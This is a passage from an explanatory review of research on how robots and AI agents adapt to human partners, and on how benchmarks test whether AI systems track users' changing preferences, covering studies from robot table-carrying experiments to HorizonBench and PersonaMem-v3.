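In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues studied the table problem with a robot as one of the carriers. The pair does best when the robot faces the door, because it can then see the doorway better. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way, and the pair makes no progress while the two disagree.

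The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that a person has a few possible ways of working and considers only the last few moves. If those moves show the robot working differently, she switches to its way with probability α, her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own. The robot can't observe α, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities whenever she and the robot disagree.

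Suppose getting through the door is worth 10 points if the pair do it the robot's way and 7 if they do it the person's way, and each turn of disagreement costs 1 point. Insisting for one more turn gains 3 points if the person switches, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above one third. Say that half of all people have an adaptability of 0.8 and the other half 0.1. A stranger has a 45 per cent chance of switching, so the robot should insist. If she doesn't switch, the chance that she is one of the adaptable people falls from 50 to about 18 per cent. The chance that she switches on the next turn is then about 23 per cent, so the robot should give way.

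I've invented these numbers to show the reasoning.

The robot in the experiments weighed its options in the same way. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared it with a robot that always pursued the best strategy and ignored the person's adaptability. Participants found the adaptive robot more trustworthy, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They rated its performance and trustworthiness about as highly as those of robots trained by cross-training, an established method in which a person and a robot practise by swapping roles.

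In A/B game terms, the robot leads, and the person takes 1/α rounds on average to follow. She may have come to prefer the robot's way, suspect that the robot has a good reason for it, or just want to get the table through the door. The model doesn't distinguish these cases because α describes only what she does.

The model also assumes that the robot's way is better. If the person has a good reason for her choice that the robot doesn't know about, the same policy will lead her to a worse result. People who readily adapt to the robot will then lose the most, because the robot gives in to stubborn people after a turn or two.

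### A robot that fails on purpose

In the bounded-memory model, a person who adapts adopts the robot's whole way of working. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) allows for people who learn one thing at a time. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) covers both kinds of model.

In one experiment, a person and a robot cleared a table by putting objects into bins. The person could put away cups, move the bins or empty a bottle of water, while the robot could pick up bottles. The robot had two weaknesses that the person didn't know about. It could knock a bin off the table when it reached for the nearest bottle, and it couldn't lift the farthest bottle if that bottle was full. The number of objects in the bins at the end depended on both their actions.

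| The robot | Person clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, she starts with a mistaken version of this table, in which clearing the cups is always enough, and plays her best response to it. After each round, with probability α, she learns the true rewards for the action the robot just took, but nothing about its other actions.

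The robot assumed an α of 0.9 and had three rounds. If it goes for both bottles every time, its expected score is 0 points in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. If it always picks up only the nearest bottle, its expected total is 6.78. The better plan starts with a failure, from which the person learns what the robot can't do.

A robot that expects people to learn about the whole table from any one failure will instead start with the nearest bottle, which earns 1 point, and then go for both. But someone who has seen a bin fall off the table has no reason to think that the other bottle is too heavy. Under the one-thing-at-a-time model, the second round then earns nothing, and the whole plan has an expected score of only 4.6 points.

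Sixty people each worked with one version of the robot. Teams scored 42 per cent more when the robot assumed partial learning. The advantage was 52 per cent in a variant where the experimenter asked people what they would do next and told the robot. With the robot that assumed complete learning, six of ten people failed to empty the bottle in the second round, as the partial model predicts. Some people did better than either model predicted. Three of eleven emptied the bottle in the first round because they had time, although they had no evidence yet that it mattered.

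Nikolaidis and colleagues also proved that if the robot can tell what the person has learned, its best plan never switches from an action the person understands to one they don't. If teaching a better action were worthwhile later, teaching it earlier would have been worth even more, because more rounds would have been left to benefit from it. This makes the best plan quick to compute. If the robot can't tell what the person has learned, it has to consider up to 3 to the power *m* states for *m* possible actions, or 59,049 states for ten actions.

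Participants tried throughout the task to get as many objects as possible into the bins. They changed their beliefs about the robot and then their strategy, but the paper describes this as a change in the person's reward function. An AI system that treated it as a preference shift might conclude that people had come to like emptying bottles for its own sake.

The experiment was short, and the experimenter told participants when the robot had failed to lift a bottle and explained a little about why. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage of failing on purpose shrank over long runs because the simulated people eventually learned everything. Failing on purpose is therefore most useful when partners have only a few rounds together. It might also reduce people's trust in the robot, which the table-carrying model is designed to protect.

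### Separating the task from the partner

A robot that changes partners shouldn't have to learn the task again. Shih and colleagues, whose account of conventions came up earlier, built this idea into a neural network with one module for the task and a separate module for each partner. The task module takes the situation *s* and gives a probability *g*ᵗ(*a*|*s*) for each action *a*. It also passes a summary *z* of the situation to the module for partner *i*, which gives probabilities of its own. The AI's policy is proportional to the product of the two:

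π*ᵢ*(*a*|*s*) = *g*ᵗ(*a*|*s*) × *gᵢ*ᵖ(*a*|*z*) / *Zᵢ*,

where *Zᵢ* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are four options, and partners score if they both choose option 2 or both choose option 4. The task module gives these two options a probability of 0.48 each and the others 0.02 each. The module for a partner who usually picks option 2 gives that option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The AI multiplies the two modules' probabilities for each option and rescales the results to sum to 1, so it picks option 2 about 87 per cent of the time and option 4 about 12 per cent. With a new partner, whose module starts with equal probabilities for all four options, it picks options 2 and 4 equally often and rarely picks the others.

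Multiplying the two modules' probabilities also lets the task override a habit. If the rewards change so that only option 1 is good, and the task module gives it a probability of 0.97, the AI picks it about 92 per cent of the time, even though this partner's module still favours option 2.

Multiplication alone doesn't guarantee this division of labour, because the network could store everything in the partner modules. During training, Shih and colleagues penalised differences between the task module and the average of the AI's policies across partners. This puts what partners have in common into the task module. The researchers proved that, if the AI always has a single best response, this average contains everything the AI needs to know about how best responses vary across partners.

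The experiments tested the network on choosing matching options, a small version of Hanabi and a block-placing game. In the block game, one player sees where a red and a blue block should go on a two-by-two grid but can move only the red one. The other player moves the blue block without seeing the target. The first player therefore has to use the red block partly as a signal, and different pairs can agree on different signals. In general, the network with the penalty adapted best to new partners. It also did better than a similar network without the penalty in tests that changed the task but kept the partners.

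The design relies on familiar partners bringing their conventions to a new task, as the 23 human pairs described earlier did. Those pairs kept the same goal and went straight from one task to the next, so their results show only that a convention can survive for a few minutes when other parts of the task change.

This design would have trouble representing a change in a user's preferences. All partners share the task module, so one person's new preference would mostly have to go into her own module, along with her conventions. The AI might then serve her well on the current task but carry the new preference into the next one as if it were another convention. The model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict her choice in another, but with real people it often does. Someone who picks the leftmost good option once, for example, will probably do it again.

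### Cooking with varied partners

Much of the research on how partners adapt to each other uses Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Players have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way, which agents trained by self-play often can't do with an unfamiliar partner.

To address this, researchers trained agents with a wider range of partners. In fictitious co-play, for example, the agent trains with many self-play agents and with copies of them saved partway through their training. Other researchers, mostly between 2021 and 2023, designed training methods to make the partners differ from one another.

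Biswas and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. First, the training partners may differ, but each usually follows a fixed policy, whereas people adapt to their partner. Second, an agent can do fairly well with a varied group by finding a compromise that ignores the individual partner.

Training two adaptive agents together would expose each to a partner that adapts, but they may develop a private code, as the self-play agents did in Hanabi.

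### Training in levels

Biswas and colleagues propose NestRL, a method that trains agents in stages, based on the levels of reasoning discussed earlier. They used a version of Overcooked with three salads, each made from two ingredients. A barrier divides the kitchen, so each player can reach only one ingredient for each salad. The pair has 40 steps to deliver any one of the three salads, and plays five games in a row. All the salads earn the same points, so the players have to agree on one without talking.

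Level 0 consists of hand-written programs that each make one particular salad, whatever the partner does. At level 1, agents train with these programs and learn to work out which salad the partner is making. The researchers then freeze the level-1 agents, so they no longer learn from game to game but still react to what their partner does. At level 2, the final agent trains with ten of these adaptive partners.

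The researchers trained six different learning methods both ways and tested them with ten adaptive partners that they hadn't met.

| Learning method | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

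All six networks did better after training with adaptive partners, although the paper reports significant results across partners for only four. NestRL's network came fourth in the right-hand column, so the benefit seems to come from the order of training, not from a special network.

The agents also learned different roles. Level-1 agents committed to a salad after their fixed partner in about 86 per cent of games. Level-2 agents learned to commit first, which they did in about 80 per cent of games, and in 84 per cent of those their partner joined in with the same salad. Going first makes sense as a best response to a partner that waits and follows, because two agents that both wait may run out of time.

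Leading is riskier when the partner can't make every dish. In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two. The level-2 agent often picked up one ingredient and held it while watching how the partner reacted. It succeeded in 77 per cent of games, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the five other methods after training with fixed partners. The researchers didn't give those five the nested training in this version, so the gap reflects both the network and the training. The agent also recovered poorly from wrong guesses. When its first ingredient didn't suit the partner, it switched 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those games succeeded.

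GPT-6.1, a language model with no training on the game, succeeded in 89 per cent of games in the easier version, where adaptive partners could make everything. This was slightly more than NestRL. When partners had limited abilities, it succeeded in only 33 per cent of games, though its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth.

### A theorem about private codes

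Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training can't produce signalling conventions. They define a signalling convention as a successful pair of policies that relies on an arbitrary code with no bearing on the task, and that fails with every other successful policy. Standing in a corner to mean "tomato" could count, but agreeing on a tomato salad doesn't, because the choice of salad is part of the task.

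The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The hand-written policies at level 0 contain no signalling conventions.
- Each new agent learns the policy with the highest possible average score against at least two lower-level partners, and some single policy can do as well as possible with every one of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the new agent trains.

The proof starts at the lowest level. Some policy does as well as possible with every partner, so an agent with the highest average score must do so too, including with partners that use no signalling convention. A policy that relied on such a convention would, by definition, fail with those partners, so the agent can't be using one. The agent then becomes a partner without a signalling convention for the next level, and the argument repeats.

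The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption and its definition of a signalling convention. An agent usually doesn't know at first which partner it has, and it may lose time finding out, in which case no single policy is perfect with all of them. Real training also doesn't reach the highest possible score, as the 82 per cent in the table suggests. The definition covers only codes that fail with everyone else, so the theorem doesn't rule out a habit that works with most artificial partners but puzzles people.

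Nine agents that had trained with a partner succeeded every time with that partner, but only 19 per cent of the time with agents from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both agents had chosen the same salad. For the six methods with nested training, success fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. But those partners came from the same kind of training, and the Hanabi results showed that agents that play well with such partners may still play badly with people.

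### What 25 people can show

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people online. Each played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, which the researchers considered the strongest of the earlier methods. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024).

NestRL's average advantage over PACE is 27.6 percentage points, but the published test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 51, so NestRL could be slightly better or much better. The same statistic implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 57 points across participants, so a fair number of people probably did no better with NestRL than with PACE. Even if the true effect equals the observed one, a repeat with 25 new people would reach significance only about 60 per cent of the time.

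The comparison doesn't show the effect of nested training alone, either. With artificial partners, PACE did about as well as NestRL once it had the same training, so people might have found that version of PACE just as good.

Over five games with the same agent, success rose with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = 0.008). Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But NestRL had learned to go first with partners who follow, so people may instead have been learning to follow it. Researchers could test this by comparing who committed to a salad first in the early and late games. Participants rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale), but a partner that leads sensibly can also seem adaptive to someone who is happy to follow.

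Participants earned the same bonus whichever salads they delivered, so they had no reason in the game to prefer one. Any change in what they made was a change of strategy. The study therefore can't show how NestRL would respond to someone who actually preferred the tomato salad, or who preferred it only in the second half.

### Norms at a simulated crossing

Pairs can develop their own habits, but people also bring expectations from the groups they belong to. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such expectations in a road-crossing game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and the two approached the same point along different paths. Players could only speed up or slow down, and a typical trial lasted about six seconds.

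Each player started a trial with 50 points and lost points for changing speed. The first to cross won another 50. If they collided, the player controlling the vehicle ended with −100 and the one controlling the pedestrian with −150. A pair could earn at most 150 points together, and a collision left them with a total of −250. Each player did best by going first if the other would give way, and by giving way otherwise.

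Ninety-six people played in groups of three, which produced 3,456 trials between two people. In each trial, two members of a group played each other while the third played a simple program. Nobody knew who their partner was, so it was hard to learn an individual's habits, and players couldn't punish a particular person for behaving badly. The study therefore measured expectations that people already had or learned from the game in general, and groups had little chance to form their own norms.

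Yang and colleagues compared trials that went well with trials that went badly and found three differences. One was that in good trials, it was clear early on who would cross first. They measured this with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the predicted probability of one of three outcomes (the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide). Entropy is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and about 0.57 bits when their probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 per cent.

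Good trials also had one player who took priority and one who yielded. The researchers measured this by giving each player an angle between 0°, for complete self-interest, and 90°, for complete altruism. The two angles added up to about 90° in good trials, less when both players raced ahead, and more when both held back. Yang and colleagues call this "value alignment", but they calculate the angles from distances and speeds. A player who slows down because she is afraid of losing 150 points looks just as altruistic as one who wants the other to win, so the angle reflects her strategy and is weak evidence of her values.

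Players who were closer or faster at the start tended to cross first. Starting position had a moderate effect on the outcome and starting speed a smaller one (0.25 and 0.18 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). When the starting positions were equal, the vehicle tended to cross first. This may reflect a norm from real roads, but the scoring also gives the pedestrian more reason to yield, since the pedestrian loses more points in a collision.

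Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into instructions for five language models, rather than leaving the AI to discover them. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers first tested them on two-second extracts from recorded trials. They then trained small, fast networks to imitate how one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, behaved under four different instructions.

Another 24 people each played 72 trials with these networks. They believed they were playing in groups like the earlier ones, but each played only with AI agents. The next table gives the average combined score of the person and the agent, calculated from the ratios in the paper, with the score of two people set at 100.

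| Instructions that the agent's model had received | Combined score |
|---|---|
| A description of the task only | Just over 36 |
| Infer the other player's intention first | 95 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | 128 |
| Follow the three principles | 143 |

The agent with the three principles did best. Its human partners also earned more with it than with the other agents, at 68 points a trial, so its gains didn't come at their expense. But an agent whose model had simply been told to be careful about collisions also beat human pairs by a wide margin. The three principles raised the combined score by 12 per cent over that simpler instruction, far less than the fourfold improvement over the bare description.

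The comparison with human pairs is also less direct than the comparison between agents, because the two sets of scores came from different people. In the human groups, pay depended on each participant's rank, which gave people some reason to try to outscore others, not just to score well. This could have made them more willing to risk a collision.

When two copies of the same agent played each other, they did much better if their instructions told them to consider who had the advantage. Without that instruction, identical agents tend to make the same choice, so both go or both wait. The advantage breaks the tie, much as the distinctive lever did for two strangers, which helps explain what the principles contribute.

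The scoring rules stayed the same throughout, so this study also did not introduce or measure a preference shift. An agent that follows the study's three principles would detect that a pedestrian had stopped caring about crossing first only through a change in her speed.

### Conventions in groups of language models

The crossing study limited what players could learn about one another, so it couldn't show a new convention spreading through a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how conventions spread in groups made up entirely of language models.

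The experimenters repeatedly paired two models at random and asked each to choose a name from the same list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had a record of its own recent encounters but no information about the rest of the group. The groups still came to share a single name, much as players do in Young's model of adaptive play. Some names won more often than others, even when individual models showed no preference between them at the start. A slight tendency in how models respond to a mixed record can be enough to favor one name, because each choice becomes part of another model's record.

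The researchers also added models that always used a different name. When this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched from the established name to the new one.

A simple calculation shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose that everyone in a very large group starts out playing A, except for a committed minority who always play B. Each of the others copies whatever most of their last five partners played. If the minority is 15 per cent of the group, the share playing B levels off at about 20 per cent. If it is 17 per cent, the share keeps growing until everyone plays B. The tipping point depends heavily on how easily members switch. If two Bs out of five are enough to persuade them, a minority of 3 per cent can convert the group, but if it takes four, the minority has to be about 40 per cent.

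The only stake the models in these groups had in the names was the points described in their instructions, which didn't change. People might hold on to a name because they like it, ask why someone keeps using a different one, or refuse to follow a partner they know to be a machine. An experiment that mixed people with committed AI agents could measure how much these responses raise the tipping point, and whether people who switch have changed their minds or are only going along with the group.

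## How often human preferences change, and whether AI systems notice

The earlier examples relied on assumptions about how often people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 160 people to complete seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as how much they liked spicy food or crowds, and others concerned values, such as helping people when it requires personal sacrifice.

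Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5 per cent changed preferences by this definition (95 per cent interval 13.2 to 21.9). Ratings that moved by at least three points changed by 3.64 points on average.

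The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be to count.

| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The whole dataset contains 83,024 ratings, but the 17.5 per cent figure uses only 5,640 of them, six before and six after each event.

### How much of the movement is noise

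People often give different answers to the same question even when their preferences haven't changed. They may be in a different mood, or unsure whether they like crowds at level 3 or level 5. Li and colleagues don't report how much ratings vary for these reasons, so we can't subtract this noise from the 17.5 per cent.

Random error in the ratings could matter a lot, by a rough calculation. If each of the six ratings had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points by accident, independently of the others, about 17.5 per cent of events would meet the definition without any real change. Random error with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in each rating would be enough to produce this.

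Independent errors don't fully explain the data. They would produce an average of about 2.2 large moves in each event that met the definition, but the actual average was 2.6. Large moves therefore tend to occur together, as they would if events really changed related preferences. Careless participants could also produce this pattern. If 23 per cent of participants answered at random and nobody else's ratings ever moved by three points, about the same share of events would qualify. The surveys included attention checks, which make that much random answering unlikely.

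The dataset allows two better comparisons. Participants rated the 52 recurring preferences in the same surveys, so researchers could check whether preferences unrelated to an event changed just as often. They could also check how often preferences changed after planned events were cancelled. If, for example, 12 per cent of cancelled events were followed by changes of the same size, the events would explain only about 5 or 6 of the 17.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues report neither comparison, but others can make both using the data they released.

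Neither would settle the matter completely. Participants picked six preferences they thought the event might affect, and some may have felt they ought to report a change. A cancelled trip can also change how someone feels about travelling.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 7.6 per cent of the event-related ratings changed by a large amount within two weeks, or about 4 per cent a week. This is twice the chance assumed in the earlier example of an AI that allows for changing rewards. The weekly figure is probably too high for an ordinary preference in an ordinary week, because it includes noise and covers preferences that people expected something new to affect.

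The participants were also unusual. Nearly all were under 40, 80 per cent were single, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data for a living may use rating scales more consistently or more mechanically than others.

### Whether people can predict their own changes

In the first survey, participants predicted how they would rate each preference at two-week intervals over the next twelve weeks, and made new predictions as the study went on. Economists call people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they will projection bias. Li and colleagues note that the dataset could be used to test for this bias, but they don't report how accurate the predictions were.

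Noise would complicate that test too. Suppose someone's liking for spicy food is steady, but her ratings vary randomly between 4 and 6. Her best prediction is always 5, so her predictions will vary less than her ratings even though she has no bias.

Whether people can foresee changes in their preferences affects when an assistant should ask about them. If they can, an assistant could ask a user who is about to start a new job whether she will still want the same weekly summary. If they can't, it would do better to ask again a month after she starts.

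### A benchmark with outdated answers

Real conversations rarely show exactly when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues tested AI systems on simulated ones. Their program first sets a simulated user's preferences and when they change. Language models then write six months of conversations that fit those preferences. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five related preferences, a rate based on the survey. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences.

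One simulated user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, likes to be comforted with stories after a break-up in September. By November, after a fire at her restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model has to choose among five replies, of which the correct one gives her three steps for the debate and one of the wrong ones tells her a story.

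The benchmark, HorizonBench, has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and 59 per cent of them concern a preference that has changed. A typical history is about as long as a 400-page book. Li and colleagues tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

On average, the models got 27.9 per cent of the questions right when the preference had stayed the same and 25.1 per cent when it had changed. All 25 did worse on changed preferences, but the average gap was only 2.7 points. Most of the errors therefore probably have little to do with change, and the best model's score doesn't mean that it misses half of all changes.

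### Why so many models scored below chance

Li and colleagues started with 45,006 questions and kept only those that five models all got wrong when they lacked the full history. This removed questions with an obvious answer and left 9.4 per cent of the original set. It also meant that the most appealing reply to the remaining questions was usually wrong.

Suppose a model works out the answer from the history 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the reply that sounds best. If that reply is right 40 per cent of the time in the original set, the model scores 46 per cent. If filtering lowers that rate to 5 per cent, the model scores 14.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but GPT-5's actual score was 13.5 per cent.

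The researchers also tried a looser filter, which kept a question if at least three of the five models got it wrong. Average accuracy was 38.9 per cent with this filter, compared with 27.0 per cent on the strictly filtered questions they used for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 53.2 to 73.7 per cent. The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences hardly moved, from 2.9 to 2.5 points.

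### How often the errors were outdated answers

Li and colleagues tested 25 models on questions about changed preferences and measured how often the models' wrong replies matched the old preference. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies to each question, 25 per cent would match. The average was 29.2 per cent, and every model was above 25 per cent.

Most of that excess comes from one part of the benchmark. The researchers used three language models to generate the questions.

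| Model that generated the questions | Number of questions | Share of errors that were outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

On more than three quarters of the questions, the average model was hardly more likely to choose the outdated reply than another wrong reply. The 25 per cent reference assumes that models would otherwise choose the four wrong replies equally often, which may not be true. A better reference would be how often models choose the outdated reply when they see no history.

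The evidence is stronger in a variant with shorter histories, where the preference had last come up within two weeks of the question and outdated answers made up 47.7 per cent of errors. Models can clearly err towards old preferences, but the benchmark doesn't establish how general this is.

### What happened when the change was stated

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each answered 200 questions about changed preferences under three conditions.

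| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 29.5) and by 11 for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models' main problem wasn't finding the evidence in a long history. Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer the change from the event.

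The evidence is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. It made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. On the questions with this control, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 21 points higher with the sentence stating the change than with the irrelevant one, while Gemini 4 Argon's was less than 6 points higher.

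GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even when the user had stated the new preference outright, so inferring the preference can't be its only difficulty. Some replies may not express the intended preference clearly, since the two models identified it about 82 per cent of the time when they read each reply by itself. GPT-6 Astra may also have rated a different reply as better suited to the situation.

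People could usually infer a change in preference when they knew to look for one. Three annotators saw a user's old preference, what she had said about the event and five possible preferences. A majority picked the intended preference for 52 of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three agreed, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 per cent with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2 per cent.

In 109 of the 200 questions, the simulated user never expressed the new preference in later conversations, and the event was the only clue. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2 per cent of these questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 51.4 per cent. When the user had later expressed the new preference, the two models got 35.2 and 65.9 per cent right. But more mentions didn't reliably help the 25 older models. On the questions from two of the three generators, those models were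 less accurate when the new preference came up more often than the old one.

Many assistants search their records and pass only a few matching passages to the model. Doing this lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1 per cent with the full history to between 40 and 43 per cent. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than picking passages at random would have. That conversation may share few words with the question, as when the conversation is about a restaurant fire and the user wants confidence before a debate.

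The simulations took their rate of change from the survey, but not the links between events and new preferences. The idea that these events would make the restaurant owner want plans instead of stories came from a language model. The survey covered food, work and risk, not how people want to be comforted, so it can't show whether real people change in this way.

### Interests that fade

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, started with more than a million records of what people had liked, saved and skipped on social media over 30 days. The records are spread across 200 users, each a composite of several real people. To protect privacy, the source dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's history from the pool. Jiang and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to add personalities, messages and chatbot conversations.

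Of the 1,554 interests tracked over the 30 days, about 77 per cent kept recurring, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent emerged and 1 per cent were short bursts. These figures describe attention, which can change even when taste does not. Someone may stop watching cookery videos because she is tired of them or because the feed has stopped showing them. In a history that combines several people's activity, the later events may also come from someone else.

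One test covered interests that end naturally, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. The system had to answer a later question without bringing back the old interest.

| System | Score | Answers that relied on the outdated interest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with notes that it revises | About 80% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with Mem0, which stores short facts and retrieves the closest matches | 56.9% | 51.4% |
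| Coding agents that search the records | About 65 to 68% | 37 to 40% |

The coding agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent when it read the whole history, and higher when it revised its own notes.

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, notes lowered accuracy instead. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were told to take notes on the relevant conversations and record any changed preference. When they answered from these notes, their accuracy fell to 21.5 and 42.0 per cent respectively. A likely reason for the difference is that a system can pass the test with expired interests just by forgetting them. Jiang and colleagues found that each revision dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of the lines in the notes. A system that has lost the line about the cruise won't mention the cruise, but one that forgets the restaurant owner liked stories still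 has to work out that she now wants a plan.

### Learning from corrections

The two benchmarks test whether a system can detect a change without help, whereas Liang and colleagues tested what a system can do when users correct it. Their system, PAHF, is the note-keeping agent described earlier. It asks the user when its notes leave it unsure, and it revises the notes after a correction.

All the users were simulated. Forty gave a household or office robot tasks such as fetching a drink, and another 20 were online shoppers. The agent first learned each user's preferences from feedback and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then replaced every user's profile with a new one and repeated both steps. They compared PAHF with agents that could only ask questions, could only learn from corrections, or kept no notes.

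| Agent | Robot tasks, old preferences | Robot tasks, new preferences | Shopping, old preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than the agent with no notes, because its old notes made it confident, so it rarely asked.

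The shopping results fit this account less well, because the same agent improved from 34.4 to 56.0 per cent after the change. Comparing scores before and after the change is also unreliable, because the agent with no notes improved on the robot tasks too, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess.

Asking questions added little to the final scores of an agent that learned from corrections. In the robot tasks, the difference after preferences changed was half a point, well within the margin of error. Asking helped mainly earlier, by preventing mistakes while the agent was still learning about a new user.

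The simulated users were more helpful than most real ones. They corrected the agent whenever it was wrong, and in the shopping test they named the exact feature that made a product unacceptable. The results therefore apply only to agents that get good feedback.

### Lag and early lock-in

Ratings contain less information than corrections. The system in *PREFER* writes personalised summaries of product reviews and learns from a single score between 0 and 1 for each summary. It keeps a weight for each of ten topics, such as packaging or ingredients, and updates it by the rule

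new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η(*f* − *b*)*z*).

Here *f* is the latest score, *b* is a running average of earlier scores, *z* is the share of the selected material that deals with the topic, and η is the step size. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a summary gets an unusually good score, the topics it covered gain weight.

The researchers simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. They compared a version of the system that always selected the highest-scoring review sentences with one that added some randomness. Both lagged behind the change, but the random version gradually shifted its weight to the new topic, while the other recovered much less. The paper suggests that randomness reduces early lock-in, in which the system keeps selecting material that fits its initial estimate of the user's interests.

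This can happen because, when the summaries contain almost nothing about the new topic, *z* in the rule is close to zero and the scores provide almost no direct evidence about it. The system is then in much the same position as the AI in the A/B game, which never saw its partner choose B.

The running average could make the problem worse. Suppose the user's scores fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and stay there, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new score. The difference *f* − *b* is −0.3 at first, about −0.1 after ten rounds and close to zero after thirty. By then the user is as dissatisfied as before, but her low scores barely affect the weights. The step size also shrinks over time, roughly halving each time the number of rounds quadruples, so a late change takes longer to learn than an early one. Both effects follow from the formulas, but the paper doesn't test how much each contributes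 to the lag.

In a separate comparison with three simulated users, the version of the system tested had an average score of 0.701 over the last 20 of 100 rounds. A language model with recent scores in its prompt averaged 0.474, hardly better than the 0.468 of one without them. However, the simulated scores depended on the same ten topics that the system used, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers generated scores from an independently built set of topics, updating the weights raised the average score by only 0.005 over a system that never updated them.

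In a different study, 61 volunteers compared personalised and generic summaries of films and shows, and chose the personalised one in 69.9 per cent of 259 comparisons. The researchers gave them a viewing scenario and asked about single summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the system can follow a real person's changing interests.

### Changes that the AI may have caused

In the tests by Li and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, and in *PREFER*, the researchers' program determined when a user's preferences changed, and the AI couldn't influence them. An assistant that kept telling stories to the restaurant owner would be marked wrong every time, whereas a real person might come to like the stories again. These tests measure how well a system follows a change in preferences, but not whether it would cause one.

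The survey participants were real people, and using AI may have caused some of their changes, but the study had no comparison group that could show this.

The social media records are even harder to interpret because a recommender system had already chosen much of what people saw. If the system shows more cruise videos to someone who has watched one, it may predict her next click correctly because it helped create her interest in cruises.

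## What happens when people use the same AI systems for months

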